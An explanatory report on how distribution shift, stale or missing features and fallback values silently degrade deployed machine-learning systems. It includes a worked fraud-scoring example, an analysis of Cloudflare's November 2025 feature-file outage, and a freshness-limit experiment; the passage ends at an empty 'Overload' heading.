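# How distribution shift and missing upstream data degrade deployed machine-learning systems, and why online learners can stall

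## What a deployed model needs from its data sources, and how the supply fails

A deployed machine-learning model is a trained program that other software uses to make predictions about live cases, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent or which video a viewer will watch next. Training fits the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to past cases. After training, the model's accuracy depends on data from upstream sources, such as sensors, databases, other companies' services and people typing into forms. Any of these sources can stop, fall behind or start sending something different. Distribution shift is a statistical difference between live data and the training data.

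Many deployed models stay fixed between training runs. Others, called online learners, keep updating their parameters as new data arrive. Online learners often cope better with a changing world, but under sustained noise or change they can stop improving even as they continue to receive data.

### One prediction, from event to score

Take an imaginary bank that scores card payments for fraud. A customer pays a merchant, and the payment enters a stream, a running log of events that other programs read. One of those programs counts recent payments on each card and turns the count into a feature, which is one input value that the model reads when it makes a prediction. Call this feature *a*: how far the card's recent activity exceeds its usual level, on some convenient scale. A second feature, *b*, is 1 if the merchant is abroad and 0 otherwise. The model adds the features up, with weights,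 to get the log-odds of fraud (the natural logarithm of the odds):

log-odds = −3 + 2a + b

The probability is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A payment with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 has log-odds of 2 and a fraud probability of 0.88. The bank holds anything above 0.5, so it holds this payment.

Counting takes time and the customer is waiting at the till, so companies compute many features in advance and keep them in a feature store. *What Is a Feature Store?* (Pienaar and Del Balso) describes two layers of storage. The offline layer keeps months or years of values for training. The online layer typically keeps only the latest value for each card, user or product, where a model can look it up quickly. Some values come from batch jobs over a data warehouse, some come from the event stream, and others (such as *b*) exist only once the request arrives. One score can depend on several pipelines that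 run on different schedules.

*Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (Rajula, 2026) points out that a value in the online store is a copy, and that the source keeps changing after the pipeline makes the copy. The staleness of a served value is the age of the newest source event it reflects.

### The label comes back

The bank finds out only later whether the payment was fraudulent, perhaps when the cardholder disputes it. That outcome is the label. *Reliable Machine Learning*, an O'Reilly handbook, describes a loop in which the system logs its predictions and what people then did, and the logs become training data for the next model.

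Each training row has to pair a label with the feature values the model read when it made the prediction. Suppose a thief makes six payments in ten minutes and the bank scores the second. A month later, a training job recomputes *a* from the complete log. If the job counts all six payments, *a* will seem to predict fraud extremely well, because it includes the four later payments. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) calls this future leakage. A model trained on such data gets excellent offline scores that do not carry over to live use.

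The usual remedy is a point-in-time join, which pairs each label with the latest feature value from before the prediction. The anti-money-laundering system in *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) enforces this cutoff by counting an event in a window of length W only if t − W ≤ event time < t, where t is the time of the payment being checked. The strict inequality excludes that payment and any other event in the same millisecond.

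Even that rule leaves a gap, because an event happens at one time and reaches the store at another. Microsoft's *Offline feature retrieval using a point-in-time join* treats the difference as a source delay, which engineers can declare so that the join skips values too recent to have been available. By default, the open-source store Feast checks only when the event happened. According to Feast's *point in time joins*, a value corrected after the prediction can therefore still enter the training row unless the engineer turns on another filter.

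Training-serving skew occurs when a system computes a feature differently in training and in service. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's practice, Zinkevich uses the term more broadly for any gap between performance in training and in service, including gaps caused by changes in the world. The narrower definition is more useful because it identifies a fault that engineers can fix. Zinkevich's test for this fault is that the same example should get exactly the same result in training and in service.

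One way to avoid the skew is to write each feature's definition once and compile it for every setting, as *KONTOGRAPH* does. Another is to save the feature values at the moment of prediction and train on the saved copy. Zinkevich reports that YouTube's home page switched to this method with significant gains in quality. Engineers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, frequently saw models improve in offline training and then do worse in live tests, and mismatched user histories were a primary cause. But the history its recommendation models use grew from 50 actions in 2023 to 100,000 in 2025, and *USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of saving full copies was prohibitive. The system it describes saves the most recent fragment with a version marker and rebuilds the rest from stored history, leaving out any record that had not yet arrived when the model made its prediction.

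How the finished training rows are used depends on whether the model learns in batches or online. In batch training, engineers periodically rerun the whole training procedure and release the new model. Zinkevich says most advertising systems need this daily. An online learner repeats a shorter cycle in which it reads the inputs, predicts, receives the label and updates its parameters. The usual update moves each parameter against the gradient, the direction in which error rises fastest, and the step size (or learning rate) sets how far it moves for a given gradient. Batch training has the underrated advantage that engineers can test a new model on fresh data before deciding whether to release it. Online learning has no pause for such a test unless somebody builds one in, so bad data can reach the parameters within moments.

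### Missing, late and changed data

If the program that counts payments crashes, the store has no value of *a* for the earlier payment, whose true values are *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. Some kinds of model cannot handle a blank, so engineers commonly substitute a default, called a fallback value, but *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* warns that this can change predictions unexpectedly. With a fallback of 0, the log-odds are −3 + 0 + 1 = −2 and the probability of fraud is 0.12. With the average of *a* in the training data, say 0.5, the log-odds are −1 and the probability is 0.27. With either fallback, the bank releases a payment that it would have held, and no program raises an error.

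Suppose instead that the counter is running ten minutes behind and the thief's spree began five minutes ago. The store returns *a* = 0, which was correct before the spree. The probability is again 0.12. The model's inputs are identical to those in the crash with a fallback of 0, so the model cannot distinguish the two cases.

The remaining fault can occur when nothing has broken. The counter is prompt and accurate, but a holiday sale has begun and honest shoppers are making repeated payments. A value of *a* = 2 is now normal for them, but the model still returns 0.88, so the bank holds their payments.

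Missing data calls for restarting the counter, late data for speeding the counter up or waiting for it, and data with changed statistics for refitting the model. These faults are harder to diagnose because one can turn into another before it reaches the model. Where a card or user has several records, Google's feature store serves the most recent non-null value, according to Google Cloud's *Serve features from online store*, so the model can receive an old reading in place of a missing one. Feast's joins treat a value beyond a set age limit as absent, so an old reading can look like a missing one. A default value that fills thousands of rows also changes the data's statistics.

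### Which part of the distribution moves

The standard vocabulary for changed statistics starts from the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting inputs x together with label y. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by the factor that changes. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, for example when the bank gains customers who travel more but a payment with given features is as risky as before. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same, for example when a new gang makes fraud more common but fraudulent payments look the same as before. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcomes that the model estimates, as in the holiday sale.

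The direction of causation can help in choosing which assumption to make. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, recommends assuming covariate shift when the inputs cause the label, and label shift when the label causes the inputs, as when a model predicts a disease from its symptoms.

The categories overlap because, by Bayes' rule, label shift usually changes P(y | x) as well. If the odds of fraud double and fraud looks the same as before, every payment's log-odds should rise by ln 2, about 0.69, so a payment that should have scored 0.12 should now score 0.21. The deployed formula still gives it 0.12 because its constant term is still −3. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* keeps the categories apart by requiring that P(x) stay fixed under concept drift, a condition that live data will seldom meet. The survey *Learning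 under Concept Drift* (2020) applies the term to any change in P(x, y). "Distribution shift" already covers any such change, so it seems better to keep "concept drift" for changes over time in how inputs relate to outcomes.

Covariate shift and label shift can also occur together. Tasche (2026) notes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that the live inputs alone do not uniquely determine such a combination. Until recent labels arrive, the bank may therefore be unable to tell how much of a change in its payments comes from new customers and how much from new fraud.

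A broken pipeline fits the same scheme, though awkwardly. Suppose that a quarter of foreign payments have *a* = 2, the rest have *a* = 0, and the formula was exactly right before the crash. With a fallback of 0, every foreign payment scores 0.12, but the real rate of fraud among them is ¾ × 0.12 + ¼ × 0.88, or 0.31. P(x) has changed because every recorded *a* is 0, and P(y | x) has changed because a recorded 0 can now stand for a true value of 2. Filling with the mean of 0.5 would give every foreign payment a score of 0.27, which is close to the average rate but wrong for each payment, since the true probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88.

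### What low training error promises

Let L(f(x), y) be the loss, a measure of how bad the prediction f(x) is when the true label is y. The expected loss of the model f under the training distribution P is

R(f; P) = Σ P(x, y) L(f(x), y)

with the sum running over all combinations of inputs and label (an integral, if they are continuous). Write Q for the distribution that the model meets in use. Its expected loss there has the same form with Q in place of P, and the difference between the two is

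R(f; Q) − R(f; P) = Σ [Q(x, y) − P(x, y)] L(f(x), y)

Training reduces R(f; P) but does nothing to reduce this difference. A model can make terrible predictions on cases that are rare under P with little effect on its training error, and those cases may be common under Q. Suppose a model errs on 1% of ordinary payments and 40% of unusual ones. If unusual payments make up 1% of the training data, its overall error is about 1.4%. If they make up half of live traffic, its error rises to 20.5% with no change to its parameters.

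*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a hypothetical case in which the pictures stay the same but every cat is relabeled a dog and every dog a cat. A classifier that had 1% error now has 99% error, and the change can't be detected from the inputs. Low training error therefore doesn't guarantee low error on another distribution without an assumption about how the two distributions are related.

Covariate shift is such an assumption, and a useful one. If Q(y | x) = P(y | x), then Q(x, y) = Q(x) P(y | x), and multiplying and dividing by P(x) gives the reweighting identity:

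R(f; Q) = Σ P(x, y) w(x) L(f(x), y), where w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

The old labelled data give the expected loss on the new distribution if each example is weighted by Q(x)/P(x), which is how much more common its inputs have become. This works only if P(x) is above zero wherever Q(x) is above zero. Otherwise the live data contain kinds of cases that the training data lack, and reweighting cannot supply them. Tasche calls the general version of this condition, absolute continuity, "a rather strong assumption". That seems right, because new products, new devices and new frauds all violate it.

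*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could easily separate the sick from the healthy, but it could do so by age, hormones, diet or exercise. The data included almost no healthy older men, the people the test would most need to clear. According to the book, conventional methods were unlikely to correct the problem.

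Where the condition does hold, the weights still have to be estimated. One way is to train a second classifier to tell training inputs from live inputs, which takes no live labels. With equal numbers of each, its odds that an input is live estimate w(x). But the weights can be very large. In the example above, each unusual payment gets a weight of 50, so 100 cases in a training set of 10,000 carry half the total weight. The ratio may even have no upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and live inputs pile up near 0. Its method truncates the estimated weights, as the classifier method can optionally do, which reduces the variance but adds some bias.

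Engineers can correct label shift in a similar way, using weights Q(y) / P(y) estimated from the classifier's known error pattern and its average output on live data. Concept drift has no comparable correction because the old labels describe a relation that no longer holds, so someone has to collect new ones. The crashed counter also requires new labels, because its fallback values changed P(y | x).

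### Why nobody notices

Ordinary software often crashes or returns an error when an input is missing or malformed. The fraud formula accepts any pair of numbers and returns a probability between 0 and 1, so an output of 0.12 looks normal even when one of the inputs is a fallback value. In Rajula's words, "The pipeline reports success; only the decision is wrong." Engineers added the fallback value to keep the service running, but it also removes the only symptom that would have alerted them to the missing data.

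Labels would expose the error, but they come late, and averages hide it. With a fallback of 0, three quarters of the foreign payments in the example above keep the right score. The wrong scores are all in the quarter with a burst of activity, which contains most of the fraud. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of model monitoring, lists both delayed labels and failures confined to subgroups among the field's common difficulties.

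Retraining can make a failed data source even harder to notice. Zinkevich writes that when a table behind some feature stops updating, the learning system adjusts, and performance decays gradually instead of collapsing. Google's app store, Play, once had a table that was six months stale, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. The model had been doing reasonably well with the stale table, so there was no obvious reason for an alarm to go off. The loss was visible only by comparison with a model using current data, and nobody was running one.

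Engineers can monitor a model's inputs and raise an alarm whenever their statistics change. This would catch another of Zinkevich's cases, a feature whose coverage suddenly fell from 90% of examples to 60%. But many shifts are harmless. Leest and colleagues imagine a shop whose logs show a sudden drop in visits from younger users. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the engineer should retrain the model. If a change of data format has corrupted the feed, retraining would fit the model to bad data. The statistical alert is the same in all three cases, so choosing between them requires information from outside the model, such as error logs, the age of the stored features and the marketing calendar.

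### How an online learner stalls

An online learner may avoid many of these problems because it refits itself as the world changes, but it depends on the same data supply. It can also stall, meaning that its error stops falling even though data still arrive. Engineers can always try a reset, which returns some or all of the parameters, or the optimiser's running record of past gradients, to an earlier or initial value. Whether a reset is worth the learning it discards depends on why the learner stalled.

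An online learner that has stalled may have reached its noise floor, the error that remains even with the best step size because the data are noisy and the target keeps moving. Its steps may have become so small that its parameters barely change, even though better values exist. If it is a neural network, it may have lost plasticity, the ability to fit new data after earlier training. A learner that trains on its own predictions because it lacks labels may collapse, as each update reinforces its mistakes until it gives nearly the same answer to every input.

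## A faulty feature file: the Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages, passing requests on to the sites and filtering out attacks. On November 18, 2025, visitors to its customers' sites got error pages for about three hours because of a fault in a file that one of Cloudflare's machine-learning models depends on. In a detailed account published the same day, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, chief executive Matthew Prince called it the company's worst outage since 2019 (Prince, 2025).

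The same bad file reached two versions of Cloudflare's software. One version crashed, and the other kept running and produced wrong answers.

### How the file grew

The model is part of Cloudflare's Bot Management product and estimates whether each request comes from a person or an automated program. A feature file lists the traits of a request that the model uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, because operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly.

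To build the file, a program queried ClickHouse for the names and types of a table's columns. ClickHouse is database software that splits large tables across many servers. On Cloudflare's servers, a database named "default" presents each large table as a whole, and another named "r0" holds the pieces stored on each server. Until that morning, the query returned only the columns in "default".

At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change that made users' implicit access to "r0" explicit. The change was part of a project to run each query under the account of the user who started it, so that one user's bad query could not harm the others. The change worked as intended, but the program that built the feature file queried columns by table name without specifying a database. It now also received the "r0" columns and wrote them into the file as duplicate features.

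The bot-detection software reserves memory for its features in advance to run faster, so it has a fixed limit of 200 features. The model was using about 60. The numbers in Prince's account are not quite consistent. He says the file doubled and the query's result more than doubled, but doubling 60 gives only 120. Either the duplicates more than tripled the list, or the file already held more rows than the 60 features in use. Either way, the new file had more than 200 features, and the software could not load it.

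### Why the network kept recovering

The engineers were gradually updating the database cluster, and the query ran every five minutes. It produced a bad file if it ran on a part of the cluster that already had the new permissions, and a good file otherwise. Each file, good or bad, spread rapidly across the network. If a quarter of the cluster had the change and the query was equally likely to run anywhere, one file in four would be bad, and the network would typically fail for five minutes and recover with the next file. Bad files became more common as the update continued, and the network stayed down once the update had reached every server in the cluster.

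Internal faults don't usually come and go like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although it runs entirely on other companies' infrastructure, so some of the team thought somebody was targeting both. In the internal chat, people worried that the outage continued a recent series of attacks that had flooded the network with traffic.

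Prince dates the start of the trouble to 11:20 in his introduction and 11:28 in his timeline. An automated test detected it at 11:31, and Cloudflare staff began investigating a minute later. They first noticed slow responses from Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products use, and tried to relieve the problem by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. At 13:05 they switched Workers KV and Access, a login service, to an earlier version of the software, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause and were working to restore an old copy. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 a good file was in place everywhere and most traffic was flowing.

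The recovery caused some trouble of its own. A backlog of people trying to log in overloaded the customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30, and engineers had to restart other services that were stuck in a bad state. Everything was working normally at 17:06. (Cloudflare later put the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes, which is hard to square with these times.)

An automated test detected this failure within minutes, but engineers took about two more hours to connect it to the feature file. The error codes showed that requests were failing, but the cause was a permission setting in a database that the failing software never contacted directly.

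### One file, two kinds of failure

Every request to Cloudflare passes through a program called a proxy, which applies each customer's security settings. In November 2025 the company was moving customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2.

FL2 is written in the programming language Rust. When the file exceeded the limit, the function that checked it returned an error. The code that called this function used Rust's "unwrap" command, which takes a successful result but halts the program if there is an error. Requests that depended on the bot module therefore got a server error instead of a web page. Successful responses also slowed down, because Cloudflare's debugging systems add information to every unexpected error and were now using a lot of processing power.

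Customers on FL, the old proxy, saw no errors. It kept passing requests along but incorrectly gave every one a bot score of zero.

According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores* documentation, real scores run from 1, for requests that are almost certainly automated, to 99, for requests that almost certainly come from a person. Zero means that the score was not computed. Cloudflare's guide *Challenge bad bots* suggests blocking requests that score from 1 to 29, unless they come from a known good bot. A customer who wrote this rule as "below 30" would also have blocked human visitors given a score of zero, whereas one who specified the range from 1 to 29 would have let them through. Prince reports only that customers with rules to block bots would have seen large numbers of false positives, and that customers on FL who did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing.

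Zero was the fallback value, and its position on the scale determined the direction of the error. It made a suspicious payment look safe in the imaginary bank's fraud model, but at Cloudflare it made ordinary visitors look like bots. If Cloudflare had marked missing scores with 100, the same threshold rules would have let every bot through.

The old proxy's failure harmed only customers who used the bot score. Engineers took advantage of this at 13:05, when they moved Workers KV and Access to the old proxy. They knew it had the fault too, but the effects were smaller, since it is much better for a storage service to answer requests with a useless bot score than not to answer them.

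But the old proxy's failure would have been harder to notice, because it added nothing to the server errors that the graph in Prince's report counts. To detect the zeros, someone would have had to watch the scores, or a customer would have had to complain that real visitors could not get in. If every customer had still been on FL, Cloudflare might have taken much longer to learn about the problem.

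In a third, even less noticeable failure that day, Cloudflare's email filter temporarily lost access to an IP reputation source, which records whether an internet address has a history of abuse. Email kept arriving, but the filter caught spam less accurately, and some of its checks for newly registered domains did not run. Prince gives no figure for the lost accuracy and reports no critical effect on customers. This is the outage's clearest example of a missing upstream source, but Prince covers it in only a few lines of a long report, and Cloudflare might not have reported it at all if its other services had been working.

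### What Cloudflare changed

Prince's report ends with four immediate tasks for Cloudflare's engineers. They would check configuration files that Cloudflare generates as strictly as files that users submit, and add more kill switches, which turn off a faulty feature across the network. They would also stop error reports from overwhelming the system and review how each proxy module handles errors.

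Seventeen days later, a kill switch helped to cause the next outage. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) explains that engineers responding to a security flaw in React, a widely used web framework, turned off an internal testing tool that was in the way. They used an existing kill switch that nobody had ever applied to that type of rule. The old proxy then looked for a result that did not exist, and customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's HTTP traffic were affected for about 25 minutes. The new proxy handled the same change without trouble. No machine-learning model was involved, but the outage shows that the old proxy was not generally more tolerant of faults, even though it had tolerated the one in November.

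Each bad change had reached the whole network almost immediately. Cloudflare released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but did not do so for configuration, which includes the feature file. In a resilience plan of December 19, 2025, it promised to stage configuration releases too. The plan also identified two places where engineers could have contained the November fault. The code that read the file could have fallen back on previously checked defaults, though the model would have lost its latest tuning. And when the bot module failed, the proxy could have let traffic through with a "passable classification" instead of dropping it.

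The company finished the work in spring 2026. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a system that receives a configuration it cannot read should now keep using the last known good one wherever possible, which the company calls "fail stale". If no good copy is available, the system either fails open, letting traffic through without the check, or fails closed, stopping the traffic. Cloudflare's engineers chose between the two for each case, according to whether reduced service was better than none. Bot Management keeps using its old file, and fails open if that file is unavailable too.

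Using the old file seems clearly right here. Cloudflare refreshes the file often because bots change, so a stale copy will miss some new ones, but a few hours of slightly worse detection is a small price compared with three hours of error pages. The argument weakens as the file ages, and *Code Orange* gives no maximum age. (Systems that serve individual feature values sometimes set such a limit.)

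Failing open is more debatable. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability engineer's commentary, treats the choice between failing open and failing closed as a tradeoff between security and reliability. In November, people who could not log in through Access got an error page and did not reach the application behind it. This was inconvenient, but a login service that admitted everyone whenever it broke would be worthless. The choice is less clear for bot detection. Failing open removes one of a site's defences, and an attacker who learned how to trigger the failure could exploit it. In its December account, Cloudflare expected some services to let customers choose. This makes sense, because a shop running a limited sale has more to fear from bots than a newspaper does.

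The new safeguards also depend on a person or a program recognising that the data are bad. If the duplicates had brought the file to 120 features instead of more than 200, the software would not have rejected it for its size, and the old file would not have been used. It is unclear whether the scores would then have been right. A staged release that reverses automatically when a service's health declines would help only if the health measures included the quality of the scores. A check for duplicate names would have caught the problem at either file size.

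Cloudflare has adopted a rule that could require such checks. Services must confirm that their upstream dependencies are in an expected state before processing anything. AI systems review new code against this and other rules, including a ban on "unwrap" outside tests and build scripts. The hard part will be deciding what to expect of each dependency. The people who wrote the original query expected to see one database, which was correct until the permissions changed.

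### How typical was it?

The Cloudflare outage began with a database permission, which has nothing to do with machine learning as such. Evidence from Google suggests that this is normal. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviews outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. It classifies each outage by whether it was an ML failure and whether it happened because the pipeline was a distributed system, meaning one spread across many cooperating machines. It concludes that most of the outages were not centred on machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline being distributed.

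*Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning. Many were errors by the program that schedules the pipeline's work. Others were errors in the data pipeline, such as joining data from several sources incorrectly.

In *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk about the same review, Google engineer McGlohon reports that 30% of the outages were "inherent to ML" and 40% were "inherent to distributed systems". The first count leaves 36 of 96 failures, or 37.5%, that were directly related to machine learning. The figures may differ because "inherent to" is a stricter test than "directly related to". A failure in a training program, for example, might be directly related to machine learning but not inherent to it. In McGlohon's figures, distributed systems were the larger category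 but accounted for less than half of the outages.

The two percentages also can't simply be added, because the classifications are separate and one outage could belong to both. The share of outages inherent to neither machine learning nor distributed systems was between 30%, if no outage belonged to both, and 60%, if every ML outage was also a distributed one. Those outages must have had other causes, such as ordinary bugs or badly tested releases.

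The review is now old and covers a single pipeline at a company with unusually large systems. A more important limitation here is that it counts only outages that someone noticed and analyzed in writing. In *ML Outage Fable*, a talk he gave the year after the review, Underwood (2021) acknowledges that model quality is hard to monitor and that many incidents are therefore first detected in public. Failures that neither the company nor the public detected are missing from any such record. If these failures more often involve data and models than crashed machines, the review will understate the share of failures specific to machine learning.

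More recently, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants described how particular incidents were discovered and how they had found the causes. Data integrity problems emerged as the dominant kind of failure, in six of the seven sessions.

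Their stories resemble the less visible part of the Cloudflare outage. One team noticed that its model was handling much less traffic than usual and eventually discovered that an upstream feature was arriving empty. Another had built a table from a second table that had stopped refreshing, so some of its data was missing. A third spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change several steps upstream. Teams in six sessions monitored their models' predictions, but teams in only two described systematic checks on the source tables, where many of these faults start. One participant called colleagues "our monitoring tool" because they got in touch when the output looked wrong.

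The third study, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 70% of whom had encountered problems in live systems. The researchers sorted the problems into seven themes, the largest of which were poor model performance (38%), slow responses (25%) and infrastructure (14%). Respondents also reported faulty data, which the researchers treated, along with drift, as one of the causes of poor performance rather than as a separate theme.

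These results look contradictory mainly because the researchers counted different things. Papasian and Underwood counted outages by cause. The six out of seven in the focus groups is the number of sessions where someone described bad data, however many stories each session included, so it doesn't mean that 86% of failures involve data. Naveed and colleagues grouped answers largely by symptom, and their respondents were quite different from Google's engineers. About two thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, and many worked with generative AI, where slow responses are a common complaint.

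The Cloudflare outage could support any of the three studies. Under Google's method, it was a non-ML failure in a distributed system because it arose from a gradual change of permissions across a cluster. The focus groups would probably have called it a data integrity problem because a table query returned duplicate rows that ended up in a model's feature file. In the survey, a customer on the new proxy would have reported a crash, which is an infrastructure problem, while a customer on the old proxy would have reported wrong scores, which is a model performance problem.

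The studies differ most in how they classify broken data pipelines. An incorrect join counts as "not directly related to ML" in the Google review, as a data integrity problem in the focus groups and as a cause of poor performance in the survey. The studies are therefore compatible with the view that many failures begin as ordinary software or data errors and reach users as bad predictions. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* similarly reports that a large share of what looks like a changing world on dashboards comes from internal mistakes, such as badly filled missing values.

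None of the studies can measure the rate of failures that nobody has found. In the survey, 44% of respondents needed one or two days to identify and fix a problem, and about 40% needed three days or more, but those figures cover only problems that somebody identified. One focus-group team joined some tables and applied some filters, and would have had no incident to report until it discovered, a few months later, that one filter was discarding a quarter of its data.

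## Features that arrive too late: an experiment on freshness limits

Cloudflare's account gives no maximum age for an old feature file. An engineer who wants a limit, for a file or a single feature, has to choose one. In a 2026 study, Rajula, an independent researcher, worked out how old a served value can get and tested what happens when a system rejects late values. The results suggest that too strict a limit can do more damage than the late data.

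### Where the delays enter

Payments take time to reach the event stream that the bank's counting program reads, so the program counts them only up to a recent moment called the watermark. The gap between the watermark and the present is the ingestion lag, L. The program recounts every W seconds and writes the result to the online store. The model reads the store after a short scheduling delay, d.

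Rajula calls W the aggregation window, which is confusing because W is not the period the count covers. One feature in the study counts a minute of activity but has a W of one second.

Suppose L is 15 seconds and W is 10, and a thief makes a payment at exactly noon. A recount at 12:00:14 covers payments up to 11:59:59 and just misses it. The next recount, at 12:00:24, includes it. Just before that second recount, the value in the store is 25 seconds behind the world, and the scheduling delay adds a little more. Nothing worse can happen if the pipeline keeps to its schedule, so

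age ≤ L + W + d

The age is lowest immediately after a recount, when it is L + d. It then climbs until the next recount brings it down again. (Age here runs from the watermark, not from the newest event. If nobody has used a card for a week, its newest event is a week old, but its count of zero can be perfectly current.)

### A limit that no value can meet

Rajula defines a feature's freshness budget as D minus the feature's age, where D is the greatest age acceptable for a decision. A value is in time as long as its budget is not negative. If the bank can tolerate an age of 20 seconds, its count is in time for about half of each ten-second cycle. If the bank can tolerate only 14 seconds, the count is never in time, because even a new value is 15 seconds old.

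To compare features with different delays, Rajula sets each feature's D to the same multiple, m, of its worst-case age, so that D = m(L + W + d). A feature can never be in time if this is less than its minimum age:

m(L + W + d) < L + d

Dividing both sides by L + W + d gives the threshold:

m* = (L + d) / (L + W + d)

For a lag of 15 seconds and a window of 10, the threshold is 15/25, or 0.60. A scheduling delay of 0.05 seconds raises it to 0.6008, the figure in the study.

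The multiple is convenient for an experiment but could mislead an engineer. If the bank recounted every second instead of every ten, m* would rise from 0.60 to 0.94, which looks worse, even though the worst-case age would fall from 25 seconds to 16. In practice, an engineer needs to check whether D, in seconds, is greater than L + d. Recounting more often does not lower that minimum.

### The simulation

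Rajula simulated a single source of random events with an added burst of activity, and computed five features from it. The fastest had a lag and a window of one second each, and the slowest was the 15-and-10-second feature above. A fixed rule combined the features so that any one of them could trigger a positive decision. Rajula compared each decision with the one the rule would have made without any delay. When a feature was late, the system fell back on the last value that had arrived in time.

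The main experiment tested 234,000 decisions, with m ranging from 0.40 to 0.65. The rule was wrong 92.2% of the time at every setting up to 0.50, 10.3% of the time at 0.51, and 0.4% of the time from 0.52 upward. The five thresholds ranged from 0.5012 to 0.6008, so the error fell sharply as the first features became usable. The slowest feature became usable at 0.61, but this did not change the error further.

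An error of 92.2% is much worse than guessing. Below the lowest threshold, no value ever arrives in time, so the system has no earlier value to fall back on. It presumably gives the same answer to every request, which would explain why the error is identical at all those settings. The 92.2% would then be how often that answer was wrong in this scenario.

At m = 0.52, about three of the five features were still late on a typical request, but the fallback was often the same number as the "late" value, which helps explain the 0.4%. If a value was in time when a request read it two seconds ago, and the program has not recounted since, the last good value is the one still in the store.

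Rajula tried two more elaborate fallbacks, one that decayed the old value toward zero and one that extrapolated its trend. Neither changed how many features were late, since that depends only on the pipeline and the limit. Above the threshold, decay did slightly worse than keeping the old value, because it shrank counts that should have triggered a positive decision.

### Waiting for the slowest feature

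Instead of using a fallback, a system can hold the whole request until every feature is in time or a timeout expires. With this policy the error never exceeded 2.4%, even at m = 0.3, but the delay grew from nothing at m = 3.0 to several seconds at m = 0.3. A feature that has just become late stays late until its next recount, which may be up to ten seconds away, and the other four features are held until then.

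When the freshness limit is below a feature's threshold, waiting cannot make the feature fresh enough, so the request waits until the timeout. Presumably the system then uses whatever value is in the store. A count that is 15 to 25 seconds old is usually close to the current count, and certainly better than no count.

Rajula concludes that fallback values are worthwhile well above the threshold and that waiting is safer near or below it. This seems right for those two policies, but a third option is to use the stored value without checking its age. Rajula defines this policy as a baseline but gives no error rate for it. If waiting works well even when it cannot make the features fresh enough, using the stored values immediately might work nearly as well, and the collapse would then result mostly from discarding usable data.

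Some systems can't wait for late features. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system at Yandex, a Russian internet company, that has to score each ad within a few hundred milliseconds to enter the auction.

### What the real software added

Rajula then rebuilt the pipeline with real software, using Apache Kafka for the event stream, Redis for the online store and PostgreSQL for the complete record of events. With the fallback policy, the error was 35.0% at m = 0.45, 1.5% at 0.50 and zero at 0.55 and 0.70.

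The change occurs close to where the formula predicts, but four settings are too few to support Rajula's description of the match as exact. At 0.50, just below the lowest threshold, no feature should have been in time, but about 3% were. The upper bound on age also failed on 4% to 6% of reads, typically by a quarter of a second. All these failures followed one stall of the host machine.

An early version of the pipeline recounted a feature only when a new event arrived, so when the events stopped, the feature's watermark froze and its age grew without limit. This is a serious bug in a rolling count, which should fall as old events drop out of the period it covers. If a thief made six payments and then stopped, the bank's count would stay at six until somebody used the card again. Recounting on a timer fixes this.

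A moving watermark also helps engineers tell a source with no new data from a broken one, which is hard to do from the values alone. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) describes a company whose pipeline for user features had not run successfully for weeks. The company noticed only because its model's accuracy dropped. A monitor that looked for unchanging values might have caught the fault, but some features are supposed to stay the same. The time of the last write is also an unreliable sign of a fault. At Dropbox, for example, a batch process writes only records that have changed, so an old write time may mean that the value is still correct.

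The real pipeline also exposed a flaw in the simulation. At m = 0.70, the fastest feature was late on 60% of real requests but never in the simulation. The simulated requests came once a second, always just after a recount, when the feature was newest. In the real pipeline, requests and recounts ran on separate clocks, so the feature's age varied between about 1 and 2 seconds. Its limit was about 1.4 seconds, so it should be late for about 60% of requests made at random moments. When Rajula randomized the timing in the simulation, the feature was late on 59.9% of requests, compared with 59.8% in the real pipeline.

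### Overload

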